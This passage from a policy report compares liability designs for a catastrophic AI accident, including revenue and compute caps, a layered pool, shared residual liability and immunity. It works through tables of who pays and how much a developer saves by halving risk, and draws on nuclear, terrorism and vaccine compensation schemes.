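The layered scheme has a $500 million retention, a $20 billion pool that all six developers share equally, and free public cover above that. Here the caps based on revenue and computing cost limit damages, although the real bills applied such percentages to penalties. In this example, victims can prove their whole loss, and the developer in the immunity row was not reckless. The last column shows how much the developer saves each year if it halves the risk.

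| Design | Developer pays | Competitors pay | Public pays | Victims lose | Developer's yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $30 billion | 0 | 0 | $70 billion | $15 million |
| Cap of $15 billion | $15 billion | 0 | 0 | $85 billion | $7.5 million |
| Cap of 10 percent of revenue | $6 billion | 0 | 0 | $94 billion | $3 million |
| Cap of 10 percent of computing cost | $0.2 billion | 0 | 0 | $99.8 billion | $0.1 million |
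| Layered scheme | $3.8 billion | $16.7 billion | $79.5 billion | 0 | $1.9 million |
| Shared residual liability | $30 billion | $70 billion | 0 | 0 | $15 million |
| Immunity unless reckless | 0 | 0 | 0 | $100 billion | $0.3 million to $5.7 million |

Halving the risk is worth $50 million a year to society, but under none of these designs would the developer save enough to buy the $30 million measure from the earlier examples. Even with no cap, it has only $30 billion to lose. (Its saving is slightly more than $15 million, because claimants can't take money it has already spent on safety. Trout notes that this effect matters less the rarer the accident. Here it is worth about $15,000 a year.)

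A family that lost a $200,000 house would recover the full amount under the layered scheme or shared residual liability. It would receive $60,000 with no cap, $12,000 under the revenue cap and $400 under the computing cap.

The layered scheme and shared residual liability compensate victims equally well, but if the developer halved its risk, it would save almost eight times as much under shared residual liability. Its competitors would together save $35 million. But if the disaster cut what each of the six companies could pay to $10 billion, victims would lose $40 billion.

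Under immunity, the amount a developer saves by taking the measure depends on whether skipping it makes a finding of recklessness more likely. If the chance of that finding is 2 percent either way, the developer saves $300,000. If the chance is 20 percent without the measure and 2 percent with it, the developer saves $5.7 million, more than under the layered scheme or either of the indexed caps. Immunity can therefore give developers a stronger financial incentive to take a well-known precaution than a layered scheme does, though it usually leaves victims with nothing.

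### Charging the developer for the upper layers

Under the layered scheme, the developer saves little by halving the risk because others pay for 96 percent of the loss. The expected cost is $20 million a year for the pool and $79.5 million a year for the public layer. If one or both charged the developer their layer's full expected cost in advance, and halved that charge when the developer halved the risk, the developer would save more and victims would still receive full compensation.

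| Who charges by risk | Developer's yearly saving |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | $1.9 million |
| The pool only | $10.3 million |
| The state only | $41.7 million |
| Both | $50 million |

The state's charge matters most because the public layer covers nearly 80 percent of the loss. That charge alone would lead the developer to buy the $30 million measure. If both the pool and the state charged by risk, the developer would buy it as long as their charges reflected at least about 60 percent of the true reduction in risk.

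A flat charge would be worse for prevention than no charge. If the developer paid $99.5 million a year regardless of its precautions, it would save only $250,000 by halving the risk, because it would no longer owe a share of the pool after an accident. The American terrorism programme charges nothing in advance, and Trout cites evidence that it has created more moral hazard among insurers than similar programmes in other developed countries.

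### A $5 billion loss and a $2 trillion loss

Now suppose the loss is $5 billion, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance. Halving the risk is worth $2.5 million a year to society.

| Design | Developer pays | Competitors pay | Public pays | Victims lose | Developer's yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Cap of $15 billion | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.5 million |
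| Cap of 10 percent of revenue | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Cap of 10 percent of computing cost | $0.2 billion | 0 | 0 | $4.8 billion | $0.1 million |
| Layered scheme | $1.25 billion | $3.75 billion | 0 | 0 | $0.6 million |
| Shared residual liability | $5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2.5 million |
| Immunity unless reckless | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 billion | $0.05 million to $0.95 million |

Four designs now give identical results, because the loss is below the two larger caps and the developer can afford it. The layered scheme no longer has an advantage for victims, and it makes competitors pay $3.75 billion that the developer could have paid.

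A $5 billion accident would probably be more likely than a $100 billion one. If its chance were 1 in 50 a year, every saving would be 20 times larger. The developer would then buy the $30 million measure if it faced no cap, either of the larger caps, or shared residual liability. Under the layered scheme, the measure would save the developer only $12.5 million, so the developer would not buy it.

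For a $2 trillion loss, the public layer's limit becomes important, so the next table shows the layered scheme with and without one.

| Design | Developer pays | Competitors pay | Public pays | Victims lose | Developer's yearly saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $30 billion | 0 | 0 | $1,970 billion | $15 million |
| Cap of $15 billion | $15 billion | 0 | 0 | $1,985 billion | $7.5 million |
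| Cap of 10 percent of revenue | $6 billion | 0 | 0 | $1,994 billion | $3 million |
| Cap of 10 percent of computing cost | $0.2 billion | 0 | 0 | $1,999.8 billion | $0.1 million |
| Layered scheme, no public limit | $3.8 billion | $16.7 billion | $1,979.5 billion | 0 | $1.9 million |
| Layered scheme, all payments end at $100 billion | $3.8 billion | $16.7 billion | $79.5 billion | $1,900 billion | $1.9 million |
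| Shared residual liability | $30 billion | $150 billion | 0 | $1,820 billion | $15 million |
| Immunity unless reckless | 0 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 billion | $0.3 million to $5.7 million |

Shared residual liability no longer compensates victims in full, because all six companies go bankrupt after paying $180 billion, but it still pays more than a layered scheme that stops at $100 billion. An unlimited public layer would pay everyone and would cost about $15,000 per American household. The designs without a pool or public money hardly differ. The family that lost a $200,000 house would get $3,000 with no cap and nothing under immunity.

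Halving the risk is now worth $1 billion a year to society, but it saves the developer no more than it did with the $100 billion loss, because the developer had already reached the most it could pay. Apart from immunity, the designs rank in the same order on prevention at every loss size, with some ties when the loss is small.

The original $100 billion accident could also lead to a $2 trillion loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The paper puts the total cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which loss of life and property made up only $56 billion. American courts usually reject claims from businesses that lost income but suffered no physical damage, so victims might have no legal claim to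 much of the $2 trillion.

### Who pays first

In most of the ten cases, the party that caused the harm pays first, directly or through its insurer. This is how the law treats reactor operators in the United States and Japan, owners of tankers and oil wells, careless doctors and rocket companies. Trout's proposal, the ARCH Act and the plans for AI pools start the same way. But the size of the first payment varies widely. Under the ARCH Act, the developer in the $100 billion example would owe everything it had, but if Congress copied the first nuclear layer, the developer's insurer would pay only $500 million.

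Terrorists can rarely pay, so their victims' insurers do. A trust funded by a tax pays for vaccine injuries. SB 3444 would usually have left victims to bear catastrophic losses themselves, and SB 1047 would have left them to claim under existing law.

Under one part of the Price-Anderson Act, taxpayers pay from the first dollar. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Department of Energy can indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear sites for their entire liability, which the Act limits to $16.6 billion per incident. Since damages give these contractors no reason to be careful, the law lets the department fine them for safety violations and exposes their employees and directors to criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. For non-profit contractors, the fines cannot exceed the management fees they earn under the contract.

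### Who sets the amount

Legislatures usually limit the total, or the amount per victim, and courts usually decide what each person lost. Statutes set the original limits for oil spills, malpractice, vaccine injuries and terrorism. For rocket launches, a regulator sets the required insurance for each flight. Under SB 1047, the largest penalty would have depended on the market price of computing. Friedman would use a formula to divide the excess among competitors. The ARCH Act and Japanese law set no limit, so the total depends on what the company has and, in Japan, on how much the state will lend or give it.

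The nuclear limit also depends on how officials count accidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, an American accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. That is almost three times the limit for a single reactor, because the industry pool would pay for each of the three. An AI statute would need a similar counting rule for a defect that causes separate disasters in several countries or industries.

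In Japan, TEPCO assesses most claims against itself, while in the United States a court official with no stake in the outcome decides vaccine claims. Victims of an AI disaster would have good reason to prefer the American arrangement.

Under Weil's proposal, punitive damages would depend on a court's estimate of the chance of a larger disaster. Trout would survey experts instead. He expects courts' estimates to be inconsistent and to ignore much of the available evidence, and he thinks companies might find good lawyers a less risky investment than safety research.

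### What starts payment

In several schemes a victim can start the process alone. People harmed by the Fukushima accident apply to TEPCO, and people injured by vaccines file a petition. Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, victims could sue within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it, and the developer could not use its terms of service to force them into private arbitration.

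Other schemes pay only after an official decision. The Treasury must certify a terrorist attack, and Congress must vote before the government pays for a rocket accident or a nuclear loss above the cap. Under Friedman's proposal, the responsible developer's competitors would normally pay only after the developer had run out of money, which a court might take years to establish.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which examines how existing liability schemes might apply to AI, expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Suppose the $100 billion loss came from 40,000 separate failures over ten months, each causing $2.5 million of property damage. The ARCH Act would apply because it adds up property damage over 12 months. California's SB 53, however, defines a catastrophic risk by the harm from "a single incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a developer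 could argue that none of the failures was large enough. If Congress copied the terrorism programme's $5 million minimum per event, none of them would qualify for federal money either.

In the existing schemes, upper layers have so far paid out only for oil spills and for Fukushima.
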